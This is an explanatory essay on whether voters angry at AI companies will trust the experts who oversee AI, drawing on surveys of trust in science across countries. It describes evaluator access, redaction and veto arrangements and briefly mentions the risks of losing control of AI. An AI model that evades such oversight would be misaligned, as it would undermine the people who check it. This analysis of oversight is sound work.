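# Anti-corporate populism and trust in the experts who oversee AI

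## What anti-corporate populism is and which experts oversee AI

Anti-corporate populism is the view that big business and its owners are a corrupt elite opposed to ordinary people, whose will should prevail. In the United States in 2025 and 2026, much of the anger at big business was directed at the companies that build artificial intelligence, the data centers that run it and the executives who profit from it. Over the same period, a fairly small group of experts began checking those companies by testing AI models, enforcing rules or assessing the research. Most of the public cannot repeat their work. People who distrust the companies may welcome these experts as a check on them or come to see the experts as part of the same elite.

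A case from November 2026 illustrates the problem. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, had examined a risk report by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. A voter who distrusts AI companies and hears on the news that an outside evaluator has found a model acceptably safe may not believe it. The voter can't easily check whether the finding is right and has to rely largely on METR's word. In a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative.

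### Populism and its targets

The political scientist Cas Mudde gave the most widely used definition of populism in 2004. Under this definition, populism divides society into a pure people and a corrupt elite, and holds that politics should express the people's general will, an idea known as popular sovereignty. Someone who thinks AI companies have too much market power and wants competition lawyers to break them up is criticizing an elite but not appealing to a virtuous people, so their position is ordinary anti-corporate politics. Even Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls "strong antibodies against corporate power" healthy in a free society, in a reply to a critic, reprinted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026).

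The theorist Ernesto Laclau thought populism creates its "people" by linking separate, unmet demands against a common elite enemy, according to *Populism, or, The Cultural Logic of Late Fascism*, an essay in the journal e-flux. This fits AI rather well. An illustrator losing commissions, a parent worried about chatbots and a town that doesn't want a data center may have little in common except the companies they blame. Such a coalition can agree on its enemy and still disagree about who should oversee AI.

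Populists also differ in whom they see as the elite, and this probably matters more for AI oversight than whether they are on the left or the right. Those who see big business as the elite tend to view a regulator as an ally, at least at first, while those who see the government as the elite view a new AI regulator as part of it. Science-related populism is the view that ordinary people's common sense should override academic experts in deciding what is true and what is researched. People who hold this view don't trust an evaluator more for having technical training.

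A person can hold one of these views without the others, but one can easily lead to another. An anti-corporate populist may conclude that a regulator now serves the industry it is meant to check, a situation political scientists call regulatory capture. That person then sees the regulator as part of the corporate elite, even if they had no previous objection to government or science.

Survey evidence shows that people who distrust business do not necessarily trust the government. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI and Data Centers*, reported on an October poll of 2,980 Americans. On data centers, 71% did not trust big technology companies at all to do what is best for society, and 59% said the same of the national government. Yet 78% thought the government was doing too little to regulate data centers. If the same people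 answered the last two questions, at least 37% of them want more regulation from a government they do not trust at all on the subject. The poll measures distrust, which is only one ingredient of populism, and these figures concern data centers, a narrower subject than AI.

Many Americans would rather have independent experts regulate AI than government or companies. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports which three entities respondents most trusted to regulate AI. Independent experts outside government and industry came first with 48%, ahead of a new federal agency similar to the Food and Drug Administration (33%), AI companies (21%) and an international organization (21%). Another 17% trusted none of the options. This looks like a technocratic attitude, the wish that experts, more than politicians,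 should make political decisions. Some of the appeal surely comes from the wording. "Independent experts" is a flattering description, and respondents were not judging specific experts with specific funders and former employers. Even so, about half of respondents did not include independent experts among their three choices.

### AI populism and the fear of catastrophe

In April 2026 the writer Jasmine Sun named the AI version of this politics "AI populism". *AI populism's warning shots* (Sun, 2026) defines it as a worldview in which AI is "an elite political project to be resisted". In this worldview, out-of-touch billionaires make the technology and push it onto an unwilling public because they want layoffs and surveillance. This has all three parts of populism: the billionaires, the public that never asked for AI, and the public's refusal, which in their view ought to count. Sun adds that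 AI populists object to a change in society that they did not choose, and don't much care whether ChatGPT is useful to them or whether driverless cars are somewhat safer.

People concerned about catastrophic risk, by contrast, think that AI systems might escape human control or help somebody build a terrible weapon, and they would think so whoever owned the company. Much of the disagreement about this risk depends on facts about the models, which evaluators investigate. Good evidence that a particular model cannot do the dangerous thing should reduce concern about that model, but it should do very little to reassure Sun's AI populist. A perfectly controllable model can still take someone's job, and the populist objects to who controls it. So the voter in the opening case might accept METR's finding in full and be no happier about AI.

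Sun describes the two outlooks as long estranged. By Sun's account, people in AI safety worked for years almost exclusively on existential risk and neglected everyday concerns such as jobs and mental health. When Sun told some of them in early 2025 about an interest in labor, they responded with a dismissive remark about "short-term harms".

The same person can hold both views, however, and many people appear to. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in September that 73% of American adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, while 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. At least 47% therefore hold both opinions. Asked which concerned them more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents, so the fear of catastrophe is partly a fear of what people will do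 with AI. It is better to treat AI populism and catastrophic concern as two sets of reasons than as two groups of people.

Some doubt that this is a new worldview. *The anti-AI backlash is an anti-elite backlash* quotes Sun's definition and replies that most people are angry at elites, not forming a theory about AI. An evaluator who stands up to an AI company can win over people who object to AI companies in particular, but people who object to elites in general have no obvious reason to exempt highly educated specialists who know the company's staff.

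### The overseers and what they need from the public

Regulators have legal powers. Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, the European Commission supervises the makers of general-purpose AI models through its AI Office. The Commission can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. From 2 August 2026, under the Act's original timetable, it can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can use these powers whether or not voters believe a particular finding. But a regulator also needs companies to comply and elected politicians to keep funding it, and both are harder to secure once voters decide that the agency is useless or bought.

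American voters have no close equivalent at the federal level. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) described a voluntary White House process in September, with companies waiting for legislation that few expected soon. State officials meanwhile make do with older laws. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October over claims that ChatGPT harms minors, in a suit modeled on an earlier consumer-protection case against Meta.

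Much therefore depends on third-party evaluators, the outside organizations that test a company's models or review its safety claims. METR is the clearest current example, and it works by agreement with the company. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access", which makes its members embedded evaluators. A Ukrainian news report, Sizov's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот»* (2026), gives the terms. Six researchers get company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

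The agreement is based on a White House accord, signed by Anthropic, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. A pledge is much weaker than a statute, and the practice is very new. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), which announced a similar arrangement with a consulting firm, acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled system for funding them.

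An evaluator of this kind cannot fine anyone or take a model off the market, so its findings have force only if people believe them. In the Quinnipiac poll, 30% of adults wanted American companies to stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, a demand that makes little sense without a credible evaluator. But the official descriptions of the job may not help evaluators earn trust. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of AI companies, writes that outside assessments may help to "build confidence in safety claims". NAAIMES (2026), a network of nine countries and the European Union that works on the science of AI evaluation, calls third-party evaluators crucial to "trusted adoption" of advanced AI. To an AI populist who complains that nobody asked the public, an evaluator whose job is to help the public adopt the product may sound like part of the sales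 effort.

Scientific panels review the research and try to state what scientists know and where they disagree. They don't judge companies' products or enforce rules. In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created one for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, and in February 2026 it appointed the panel's 40 members over American objections. The members serve in a personal capacity, and the resolution that created the panel asks them for reports that inform policy without prescribing it.

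A panel depends on people with different policy goals arguing from the same account of the evidence. Someone who wants a ban on advanced AI and someone who wants no regulation could both accept a panel's description of what current models can do. There is not yet much of an account for them to accept. Cotra (2026), an evaluator at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that the field lacks a shared understanding of how large the current risk of losing control of AI is, what companies are doing about it and how well their efforts work.

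### What people trust, and whether they should

"Do you trust them?" combines several questions. A standard account of trust in organizations, which Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman published in 1995, separates ability (are they competent?), integrity (are they honest?) and benevolence (do they mean well by people like me?).

The complaint against AI companies is mostly about the last of these. In the October survey, 71% did not trust big technology companies to act in society's best interest, and *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (Johnson, 2026) makes the same point about voters and the leaders of AI companies. Neither finding implies that people think the companies are incompetent, and being impressed by what a company has built can make someone distrust it more.

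In its announcement, Anthropic asks that evaluators have expertise and hold no equity in the company they evaluate, which covers competence and much of integrity. Critics who attack METR's personal ties to AI companies are questioning its integrity. Goodwill gets less attention and may be the hardest of the three to establish. A voter could accept that METR's staff are able and honest but still feel that they are guarding against dangers that worry other people, while the voter is worried about next year's wages.

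Cotra writes that outside scientists will have to trust that METR is not lying, but should not have to trust its judgment on hard scientific questions. Under this proposal, METR should publish enough evidence for them to reach their own conclusions, which also lets outsiders tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. The approach is sensible, but it helps voters only indirectly, through scientists who have read the evidence, and redactions limit what those scientists can check.

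Public trust in an institution can change separately from its trustworthiness, meaning whether it deserves that trust. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published for METR on 20 October, was based only on Anthropic's internal report, under terms older than the new access agreement. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions during the publication process. A voter who learns about the veto might still trust the review a little less, and would be right to, because if a company can block unfavorable reviews, the published ones are a filtered sample and readers cannot see what was blocked.

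The November assessment drew on far more non-public information, so METR was better placed to be right, and its judgment probably deserved more trust than before. But Anthropic could redact any non-public information in the assessment, not just the narrow categories in the October announcement. Outsiders could not examine much of what had persuaded METR, so the public had little means of telling whether its judgment deserved more trust.

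"Eroding trust" can mean two different things, though a poll would record the same drop for both. Confidence in an evaluator may fall because people learn that a company held a veto over its work, in which case their opinion has become more accurate. It may also fall because of a rumor that METR depends on money from the leading AI companies, though METR says it accepts none. In that case, the public has lost a source it had reason to believe.

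## Whether people who distrust elites also distrust scientists

Whether voters who are angry at AI companies will believe an outside evaluator depends partly on whether their anger extends to experts. European surveys suggest that people who vote for populist parties trust scientists a little less than other voters do, mostly because they trust politicians and public institutions less. It is much less clear whether hostility to big business has the same effect, since the standard surveys include few questions about business. Nearly all of this research also concerns scientists in general, and an AI evaluator who works in a company's office is an unusual kind of scientist, so the results apply only loosely to AI oversight.

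### How researchers measure populism

Political scientists usually measure populism among voters by asking how far they agree with a list of statements. The best-known list comes from *How populist are the people* (Akkerman, Mudde and Zaslove, 2014). One of its statements is "I would rather be represented by a citizen than by a specialized politician". Another is that the people, not politicians, should make the most important policy decisions. The study also measured two rival outlooks: pluralism, which values compromise between groups with different interests, and elitism, which would leave decisions to a capable few.

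In these statements, "the elite" means politicians. Someone who despises technology executives but likes their own senator could get a low score, even if they see politics as a struggle between ordinary people and big business. *How populist attitudes scales fail to capture support for populists in power* argues that this is a general weakness of such scales, which miss hostility to business leaders, journalists and academics. It found that the scales help predict votes for populist parties in opposition but not for populist parties in government, whose supporters have less reason to complain about politicians. American surveys taken under President Trump probably have the same problem.

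### Measuring populism about science

Niels Mede, Mike Schäfer and Tobias Füchslin designed a separate scale for populism about science, called SciPop. It has eight statements, two for each of four dimensions. *Perceptions of science, science communication, and climate change attitudes in 68 countries*, which documents a survey of 71,922 people in 2022 and 2023, lists all eight. The table gives one statement from each dimension and an imaginary respondent's average score for both statements in that dimension, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

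| Dimension | Sample statement | Example score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people are virtuous | "Ordinary people are of good and honest character" | 4.5 |
| The academic elite is corrupt | "Scientists are only interested in their own advantage" | 4.0 |
| The public should influence what scientists study | "Ordinary people should have influence on the work of scientists" | 1.5 |
| Common sense should decide what is true | "Our society should rely more on common sense than on scientific studies" | 3.5 |

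The four scores average about 3.4, which is above the midpoint and makes the respondent look like a mild populist. The lowest score is 1.5, and by that measure the respondent isn't a populist. SciPop's designers recommend using the lowest score because they define science-related populism as the combination of all four views, so strong agreement with some can't make up for the absence of another. This respondent thinks scientists are selfish but doesn't want to direct their research.

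Wuttke, Schimpf and Schoen (2020), in *When the Whole is Greater Than the Sum of its Parts*, made the same case for political populism. Averaging can still give a fairly high populism score to somebody who thinks politicians are corrupt but opposes giving more power to the people. Most researchers who measure political populism take an average anyway. In a large German survey that Wuttke and colleagues analyzed, scores from the two methods correlated at 0.89, so they ranked people in much the same order. The scores differed mainly for people who held some populist views strongly and rejected others.

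The 68-country dataset paper and the Swiss survey discussed below both use a respondent's lowest dimension score as their SciPop score. This method is right for deciding who counts as a populist about science, but it can mislead anyone trying to predict how people will treat AI overseers. The imaginary respondent scores only 1.5 and still thinks that scientists are out for themselves. Such a person doesn't want to run an AI evaluation but may well not believe its result.

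In the 68-country data, people's SciPop scores correlated at only −0.13 with how honest and ethical they thought scientists were. Responses on the "academic elite is corrupt" dimension alone correlated at −0.34 with overall trust in scientists. The comparison is rough because the measures of trust differ, but asking people whether they think experts are corrupt is probably a better way to predict whether they will believe an expert than asking whether they are full-blown populists about science.

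### Who holds these views

Mede, Schäfer and colleagues (2022), in *Who supports science-related populism?*, used SciPop in a telephone survey of 1,050 people in Switzerland in June and July 2019, before the pandemic. Only 2.8% endorsed all four dimensions, scoring at least 4 on each. Another 55.1% rejected at least one dimension, scoring 2 or less on it. The remaining 42% were in between.

The 2.8% figure is low partly because the rule is strict, and parts of the outlook were much more common. The average score for putting common sense ahead of scientific studies was 3.16, a little above the midpoint, while the average for thinking the academic elite is corrupt was 2.77, a little below it. The Swiss were therefore more willing to overrule scientists than to condemn them, the reverse of the imaginary respondent. Single questions can produce much higher figures. Mede and colleagues cite an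 American survey in which 44% said experts deserve less trust than ordinary people. "Populism about science" can therefore look rare or widespread depending on whether the number comes from a whole scale or one statement.

Populism about science also seems to be less common than populism about politics. When each respondent was scored by their lowest dimension, political populism averaged 2.98 in a 2019 German survey, while science-related populism averaged 2.22 in the Swiss survey. Mede and colleagues made four such comparisons with earlier surveys, and science-related populism was lower in three. The surveys used different questions and some covered different countries, so the size of the gap doesn't mean much.

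People with higher SciPop scores tended to have less personal contact with science and to do worse on a short test of scientific knowledge. They also took slightly more interest in science, although this link disappeared when the researchers averaged the dimensions. University graduates and people with only compulsory schooling both scored lower than people who had stopped at secondary school, so less education didn't always go with more hostility to experts. Age, gender, religiosity and living in a city made little difference to the overall score. Together, the factors the researchers measured explained only about 18% of the variation in scores.

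In the Swiss results, after allowing for other factors, people who trusted scientists less were more likely to call the academic elite corrupt and to put common sense first, but no more likely to want a say in what scientists study. A demand for public influence over research is therefore poor evidence of distrust. AI evaluators who treat every such demand as an attack on expertise will misread some of the people making it.

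Only 2.6% of the calls led to a completed interview, and people who distrust researchers may be especially likely to hang up, so the true share of populists about science in Switzerland could be higher than 2.8%. An American figure could be higher still, because Switzerland has high trust in science and little partisan fighting over it.

### Anti-intellectualism and the wish for expert rule

Anti-intellectualism is a general distrust of experts and intellectuals. Unlike science-related populism, it doesn't require wanting ordinary people to take over the experts' work. The political scientist Eric Merkley studied it in *Anti-Intellectualism, Populism, and Motivated Resistance to Expert Consensus* (2020), using the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of Americans, and an online survey of 3,600 people. Anti-intellectual respondents were more likely to reject scientists' positions on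 climate change, nuclear power, genetically modified food and water fluoridation. The association was stronger among respondents more interested in politics. When Merkley told strongly anti-intellectual participants what the experts agreed on, they became more opposed to it.

Merkley also showed populist rhetoric to some randomly chosen participants. Even when the rhetoric did not mention experts, it strengthened the influence of people's existing distrust of experts on how they judged an expert consensus. This should worry AI safety advocates who want to use anger at the companies, because a speech against billionaires might make some listeners less receptive to an evaluator the speaker never mentioned. There is little reason to expect the same from people who trust experts, since the effect depends on existing distrust. Merkley's experiment was also not about AI, and a survey experiment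 can't show whether the effect outlasts the survey.

Some people who are fed up with politicians want more power for experts. In *People Haven't Had Enough of Experts*, Eri Bertsou and Daniele Caramani measured these technocratic attitudes in nine European democracies and separated them into a belief in expertise, a belief that an elite should govern, and a dislike of ordinary politics. Populists share the dislike of politics but want to replace the politicians with the people. So someone who is disgusted with Congress may or may not welcome an expert AI regulator. Mede and colleagues re-analyzed Bertsou and Caramani's data and found that 12% of Italians and 15% of Romanians strongly agreed with trusting the wisdom of ordinary people over the opinions of experts, a substantial minority but far fewer than distrust politicians.

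Some of the Americans who chose independent experts in the Navigator Research poll may like experts mainly because they are neither politicians nor executives. In that case, their support could weaken if evaluators came to resemble either group.

### How distrust of politicians reaches science

*A four-level model of political polarization over science* (Rekker, 2025) gives the clearest picture of how populism and distrust of science are connected. Rekker analyzed answers from 5,306 people in ten European countries and measured populism using experts' ratings of the party each person had voted for in the last national election. Respondents also rated their trust in seven institutions, including parliament, politicians, the police and the United Nations, and later rated their trust in universities, scientists and the scientific method.

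Rekker then used a structural equation model, which estimates several relationships at once and can show how much of the link between populism and distrust of science runs through distrust of institutions. The estimates are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary:

- Voting for a party one standard deviation more populist went with 0.30 less trust in institutions.
- Each standard deviation of lost trust in institutions went with 0.33 less trust in science.
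- Multiplying the two gives an indirect link of about 0.10 between populist voting and distrust of science.
- The direct link, which did not run through distrust of institutions, was only 0.06.

Distrust of institutions therefore accounted for about 60% of the total link of 0.16. Rekker concludes that populist voters' rejection of science is mostly a byproduct of their general distrust of the elite. If that is right, explaining the science better would do little to change these voters' minds, and clearer reports from AI evaluators would do little to gain their trust.

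The simple correlation between populist voting and trust in science was also small, at −0.15, so a person's vote accounts for about 2% of the variation in trust. Trust in science was high overall, so even the people who trusted it less were seldom hostile to it. Most people who voted for a populist party would presumably listen to a scientist.

The model assumes that distrust of institutions leads to distrust of science, but this kind of survey can't prove it. Someone who lost faith in scientists during the pandemic might then have stopped trusting the government that relied on them. Rekker cites studies that followed the same people over time, in which populist voting predicted later skepticism about science, but not the reverse. Political discontent and populist voting, by contrast, seem to reinforce each other.

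Rekker also asked about belief in six scientific claims. The one most like an AI safety finding was that genetically modified crops make farming more productive without health risks for consumers. Even after accounting for trust in science and in agricultural science, trust in institutions had an association of 0.12 with believing this claim, compared with 0.08 for trust in agricultural science. For the other five claims, which included human-made climate change and the expansion of the universe, the association with trust in institutions was 0.06 or less.

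Rekker does not explain the difference. One possibility is that large companies sell genetically modified crops while scientists and regulators vouch for them, so the claim sounds like an official assurance about a company's product. A finding that an AI model is acceptably safe could sound the same way. A voter could trust computer scientists in general and still doubt that finding because they distrust the institutions involved.

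### Left-wing and right-wing populists

Left-wing populists more often treat big business as the enemy, while right-wing populists tend to concentrate on government, the media and cultural elites. If the choice of enemy matters, the two groups should differ in how much they trust scientists. Rekker did not analyze them separately, but the model allows a rough comparison. People one standard deviation further to the right had about 0.12 less trust in science, counting direct and indirect links. Among people who voted for parties one standard deviation more populist than average, the model predicts that a voter one standard deviation to the left of average trusts science 0.04 less than average, and a voter one standard deviation to the right trusts it 0.28 less.

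On these numbers, left-wing populists trust science about as much as the average voter does, which would help anyone trying to use anti-corporate anger to build support for AI oversight. But the calculation adds the effect of populism to the effect of ideology, and the published estimates can't rule out that populism reduces trust in science more on one side of the political spectrum than on the other.

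The Swiss survey points weakly in the same direction. Left-leaning respondents had slightly lower SciPop scores than moderates. Mede and colleagues report no significant difference between moderates and right-leaning respondents, but their estimate of that difference was slightly larger than the one for the left, and less certain. The survey is therefore too small to show that the center and the right are alike.

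Outside Europe and North America the pattern is much less regular. In *Trust in scientists and their role in society across 68 countries*, Cologna, Mede and colleagues (2025) found no credible relationship between left–right position and trust in scientists in 41 countries. In some Eastern European, Southeast Asian and African countries, people on the right trusted scientists more. In the United States, liberals trusted scientists more than conservatives did, but where people placed themselves on a left–right scale made no difference. The researchers suggest that what party leaders say about scientists may matter more than ideology. Left-wing populists might then trust scientists partly because their leaders have not attacked scientists, and that could change if a prominent anti-corporate politician accused AI evaluators of working for the industry.

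The same survey measured how far people favor a society in which some groups dominate others. Those who favored it trusted scientists slightly less and scored higher on SciPop. People who resent billionaires because they dislike hierarchy would therefore be expected, if anything, to trust scientists slightly more. This fits poorly with the idea that populism about science is just another form of anger at the powerful. However, the correlations are small, and the four questions about hierarchy did not measure the attitude very reliably.

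The left and right also differ in which sciences they trust less. After allowing for general trust in science, Rekker found that people on the right had less trust in environmental science and sociology, while those on the left had less trust in economics and agricultural science. Some researchers explain this by distinguishing impact science, which studies the harm that industry does, from production science, which helps industry make things. AI evaluators do impact science, but many have the same training as the people who build the models. Some people on the right could therefore see them as meddlers, and some on the left could see them as industry insiders.

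### Hostility to business

None of these studies shows whether hostility to economic elites, by itself, makes people distrust scientists. To test this properly, researchers would need to ask the same people separate questions about business leaders, politicians and scientists. They would then check whether people who are more hostile to business trust scientists less than others with the same political ideology, trust in politicians and tendency to believe in conspiracies.

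The control for trust in politicians matters because some people distrust everybody in authority, and without it their general distrust would look like an effect of their feelings about business. Leaving out ideology could instead hide a real effect of hostility to business, because people on the left tend to be more hostile to big business and, in many Western countries, more trusting of scientists.

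It is harder to decide whether to control for conspiracy belief. Someone who believes that hidden groups run the world will probably distrust both companies and scientists, which is a good reason to control for it. But suppose a person comes to distrust AI companies, decides that the companies have secretly paid off researchers, and then stops believing the researchers. In that case, distrust of companies leads to distrust of scientists through the conspiracy belief, so controlling for that belief would remove part of the effect the test is meant to find. A survey that followed the same people over several years could help show whether the distrust of companies or the conspiracy belief came first.

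The existing data are far from enough for this test. Rekker's seven institutions include no companies, and neither Rekker nor the Swiss and 68-country surveys measured belief in conspiracies. The one SciPop statement that mentions business reads "Scientists are in cahoots with politicians and businesses". People could agree with it because they suspect the government, industry or both. *The Effect of Science-Related Populism on Vaccination Attitudes and Decisions*, based on a survey of 870 people in Germany and Austria, worded the statement slightly differently but still combined politics and business. Researchers could run part of the test on the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans for decades about their confidence in major companies, Congress and the scientific community.

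Some indirect evidence suggests that people can turn to scientists because they distrust other elites. Cologna and colleagues were surprised to find slightly higher trust in scientists in countries with more income inequality, a pattern that came largely from countries with a lot of corruption. They suggest that people there may see scientists as a trustworthy alternative to corrupt governments and political and economic elites. In some of the more corrupt countries, trust in scientists ranks much higher than trust in government.

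This is a comparison between countries, so it can't show that the individuals who most resent the rich are the ones who trust scientists. The statistical test behind it also had only about a 25% chance of detecting the effect. The result doesn't contradict Rekker, who compared people within countries and found that those who trusted institutions also trusted science. A country can have low trust in government and high trust in scientists even if the citizens who trust government more also tend to trust scientists more.

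Hostility to business probably does little to reduce trust in scientists whom people see as independent of business. The left-wing pattern and the evidence from corrupt countries both suggest this, though neither is strong. AI evaluators can't rely on being seen as independent, because many of them do work closely with the companies. The claim that they are "in cahoots" with business may be unfair, but people can find it plausible without already being hostile to science.

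## What the pandemic did to trust in scientists

During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments closed schools and businesses largely on the advice of scientists most people had never heard of. The pandemic is the best recent test of what happens to trust in experts when their judgments affect everybody's daily life, as those of AI overseers may one day do. In Germany and Britain, average trust in scientists rose. In the United States it fell by about ten percentage points, and nearly all of the lasting loss was among Republicans.

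### Germany and its neighbors

The clearest before-and-after figures come from the German Science Barometer, a survey that the nonprofit Wissenschaft im Dialog has run since 2014. Bromme, Mede and colleagues compared its September 2019 wave with three waves from 2020 in *An anchor in troubled times* (2022). Each wave was a telephone survey of about 1,000 people. In September 2019, 46% of Germans said they trusted science and research. In mid-April 2020, about a month into the first restrictions, 73% did. By November, the figure had fallen to about 60%.

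Little of this change involved people who distrusted science, who made up 8% of respondents before the pandemic and between 6% and 9% in 2020. The undecided share fell from 46% to 21% and then rose to 31%. Each wave of the survey had different respondents, so it can't track individuals, but it looks as though many people who had never thought much about scientists formed an opinion because of the pandemic. Most voters presumably have no settled opinion of AI evaluators either, and they could form one quickly after a serious AI incident.

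Some of the gain in trust probably had little to do with science. In 2019, only 16% of Germans trusted politics. In April 2020, 44% trusted what politicians were telling them about the virus, though by November that had fallen to 32%. The 2019 and 2020 questions differ, but the pattern suggests that people rallied behind whoever was in charge. This fits Rekker's finding that trust in science tends to go with trust in institutions generally.

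Trust did not rise equally for everyone. After allowing for other factors, people with the school-leaving certificate needed for university scored 0.24 points higher on the five-point trust scale than people without it in 2019, and 0.55 points higher in November 2020. Supporters of the AfD, a right-wing populist party, trusted science about as much as other people in 2019 but scored 0.47 points lower than them in November 2020, although this estimate is imprecise. The AfD difference mostly disappeared when Bromme and colleagues also accounted for people's trust in politicians and journalists and their beliefs about the pandemic.

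Later waves suggest that Germany kept part of the increase. Wissenschaft im Dialog's *Anhaltend hohes Vertrauen in Wissenschaft und Forschung* (2022) put trust at 62%, 16 points above the 2019 figure, and the survey's project manager described the 2024 wave as stable in Leopoldina's *Trust in science remains stable* (2025). Wissenschaft im Dialog (2025) then replaced telephone interviews with an online panel, which limits comparison with earlier years. Wissenschaft im Dialog's *WiD-Lunchtalk* (2026) cites the newest wave, published in November 2026, as confirmation that trust in science is in good shape in Germany, and adds that public perception is often gloomier than the data.

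Neighboring countries look similar. The Austrian Academy of Sciences (OeAW, 2024) found that 73% of Austrians had high trust in science in 2024, three points more than in 2022. In Switzerland, *Wissenschaftsbarometer 2025* (Schäfer, Mede and Metag, 2025) reported a stable 60%, with slightly more skeptics than before.

The pandemic also seems to have weakened the belief that common sense beats expertise, at least at first. Mede and Schäfer surveyed the same Swiss people before and after the outbreak and found that science-related populism had fallen. In Germany, 35% of respondents agreed in 2019 that society should rely more on common sense and did not need scientific studies. In April 2020, 23% agreed when asked the same about the coronavirus. Common sense probably appeals less as a guide to a new virus. People may feel much more qualified to judge AI, since they use it every day.

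### Britain: more trust and a wider spread

In June 2021, several months after the first vaccines, Radrizzani, Fonseca and colleagues asked 2,035 British adults whether they trusted scientists more or less than at the start of the pandemic. Of these, 33% said more, 7% said less and 60% reported no change (*Both trust in, and polarization of trust in, relevant sciences have increased*, 2023).

People aren't very good at remembering their old opinions, so the researchers added two checks. They asked the same question about geologists, who had nothing to do with the pandemic, and 90% reported no change. They also asked about pharmaceutical companies, naming Pfizer as an example to a random half of respondents and GlaxoSmithKline to the other half. Pfizer was famous for its vaccine, while GlaxoSmithKline had hardly been in the news. Trust rose more when the question named Pfizer. Anti-corporate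 politics often targets drug companies, yet one of them gained trust by visibly supplying something people wanted.

The average rose, but opinions spread further apart. Respondents recalled how far they would have agreed, before the pandemic, that people in charge of new genetic science "cannot be trusted to act in society's interests", and then said how their view had changed. The researchers combined the two answers into a current score for each person. These scores varied more than they would have if the changes had been shuffled at random among respondents, because people who started out distrustful tended to report becoming more so. One weakness is that respondents gave both answers at one sitting, so someone who is angry at scientists today may exaggerate both how skeptical they used to be and how much their view has changed.

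Political attitude did not predict whose trust in scientists changed in 2021. King's College London's *Polarised trust in scientists driven by values, identity and politics* (2026) found that it now helps predict who trusts scientists, with the widest political divide over climate researchers. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns change during the pandemic and the second concerns levels of trust five years later. More in Common's *Britain Talks Trust in Science* (2026) similarly reports solid overall trust but deepening social divides.

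According to Research Agenda's *Data* (2026), 63% of the 4,262 adults in the King's survey rated their trust in scientists at seven out of ten or higher, and only 5% rated it at three or lower. But just 42% had high trust in scientists who work for the government, and 34% in those who work for private companies. Judgments of expertise mattered less to trust than whether people felt scientists were "on the side of people like them". These results should worry anyone designing AI oversight, because a regulator's experts work for the government and an embedded evaluator works in a company's office, even if the company doesn't employ them.

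### The American decline

*Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, 2026) tracks confidence in scientists by party from before the pandemic to October 2025. The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked people how much confidence they have in scientists to act in the public's best interests. The table shows the percentage of each party, including people who lean toward it, who answered "a great deal" or "a fair amount".

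| Survey | All adults | Republicans | Democrats | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | 86 | 82 | 91 | 9 |
| April 2020 | 87 | 85 | 91 | 6 |
| November 2020 | 84 | 77 | 91 | 14 |
| December 2021 | 77 | 63 | 90 | 27 |
| September 2022 | 77 | 63 | 89 | 26 |
| October 2023 | 73 | 61 | 86 | 25 |
| October 2024 | 76 | 66 | 88 | 22 |
| October 2025 | 77 | 65 | 90 | 25 |

The share of Republicans with confidence in scientists fell 22 points in 20 months and has regained almost none of that loss. Democrats' confidence dipped slightly and recovered. The share of Republicans with "a great deal" of confidence fell proportionally more, from 27% in April 2020 to 13% in October 2025.

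Even so, scientists remain one of the most trusted groups in the country, level with the military and well ahead of business leaders and elected officials. Most Republicans still have at least a fair amount of confidence in them. Views of science itself have also become less positive. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 61% of Americans think science has had a mostly positive effect on society, down from 73% in 2019. Democrats are now much more likely than Republicans to think so, a gap that was far smaller before the pandemic.

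Other surveys have found more positive results. Research!America (2026), which campaigns for health research, found that confidence in scientists was 78% in January 2025 and had risen five points by January 2026. In the Nature feature *The surprising truth about trust in science*, Pearson (2026) argues that the data don't support claims that trust has collapsed. That is right for the country as a whole but leaves out how much trust changed among Republicans.

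There is little sign that anger at business drove the change. In the Pew survey, 54% of Republicans thought private investment would produce enough scientific progress without government money, compared with 21% of Democrats. More Republicans credited private companies than universities with a large contribution to science. The Americans who lost the most confidence in scientists are therefore, on average, fairly friendly to corporate research. This makes the best-known recent loss of trust in American scientists a poor example of anti-corporate populism harming experts, though it doesn't show that such populism is harmless to them.

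### Trust around the world

Cologna and colleagues ran the broadest survey of trust in scientists after the worst of the pandemic. Between November 2022 and August 2023, their consortium of 241 researchers gave people in 68 countries the same online questionnaire, in 37 languages. Twelve questions covered whether scientists are competent, honest, well-meaning and open to other people's views. Average trust was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country's average was low.

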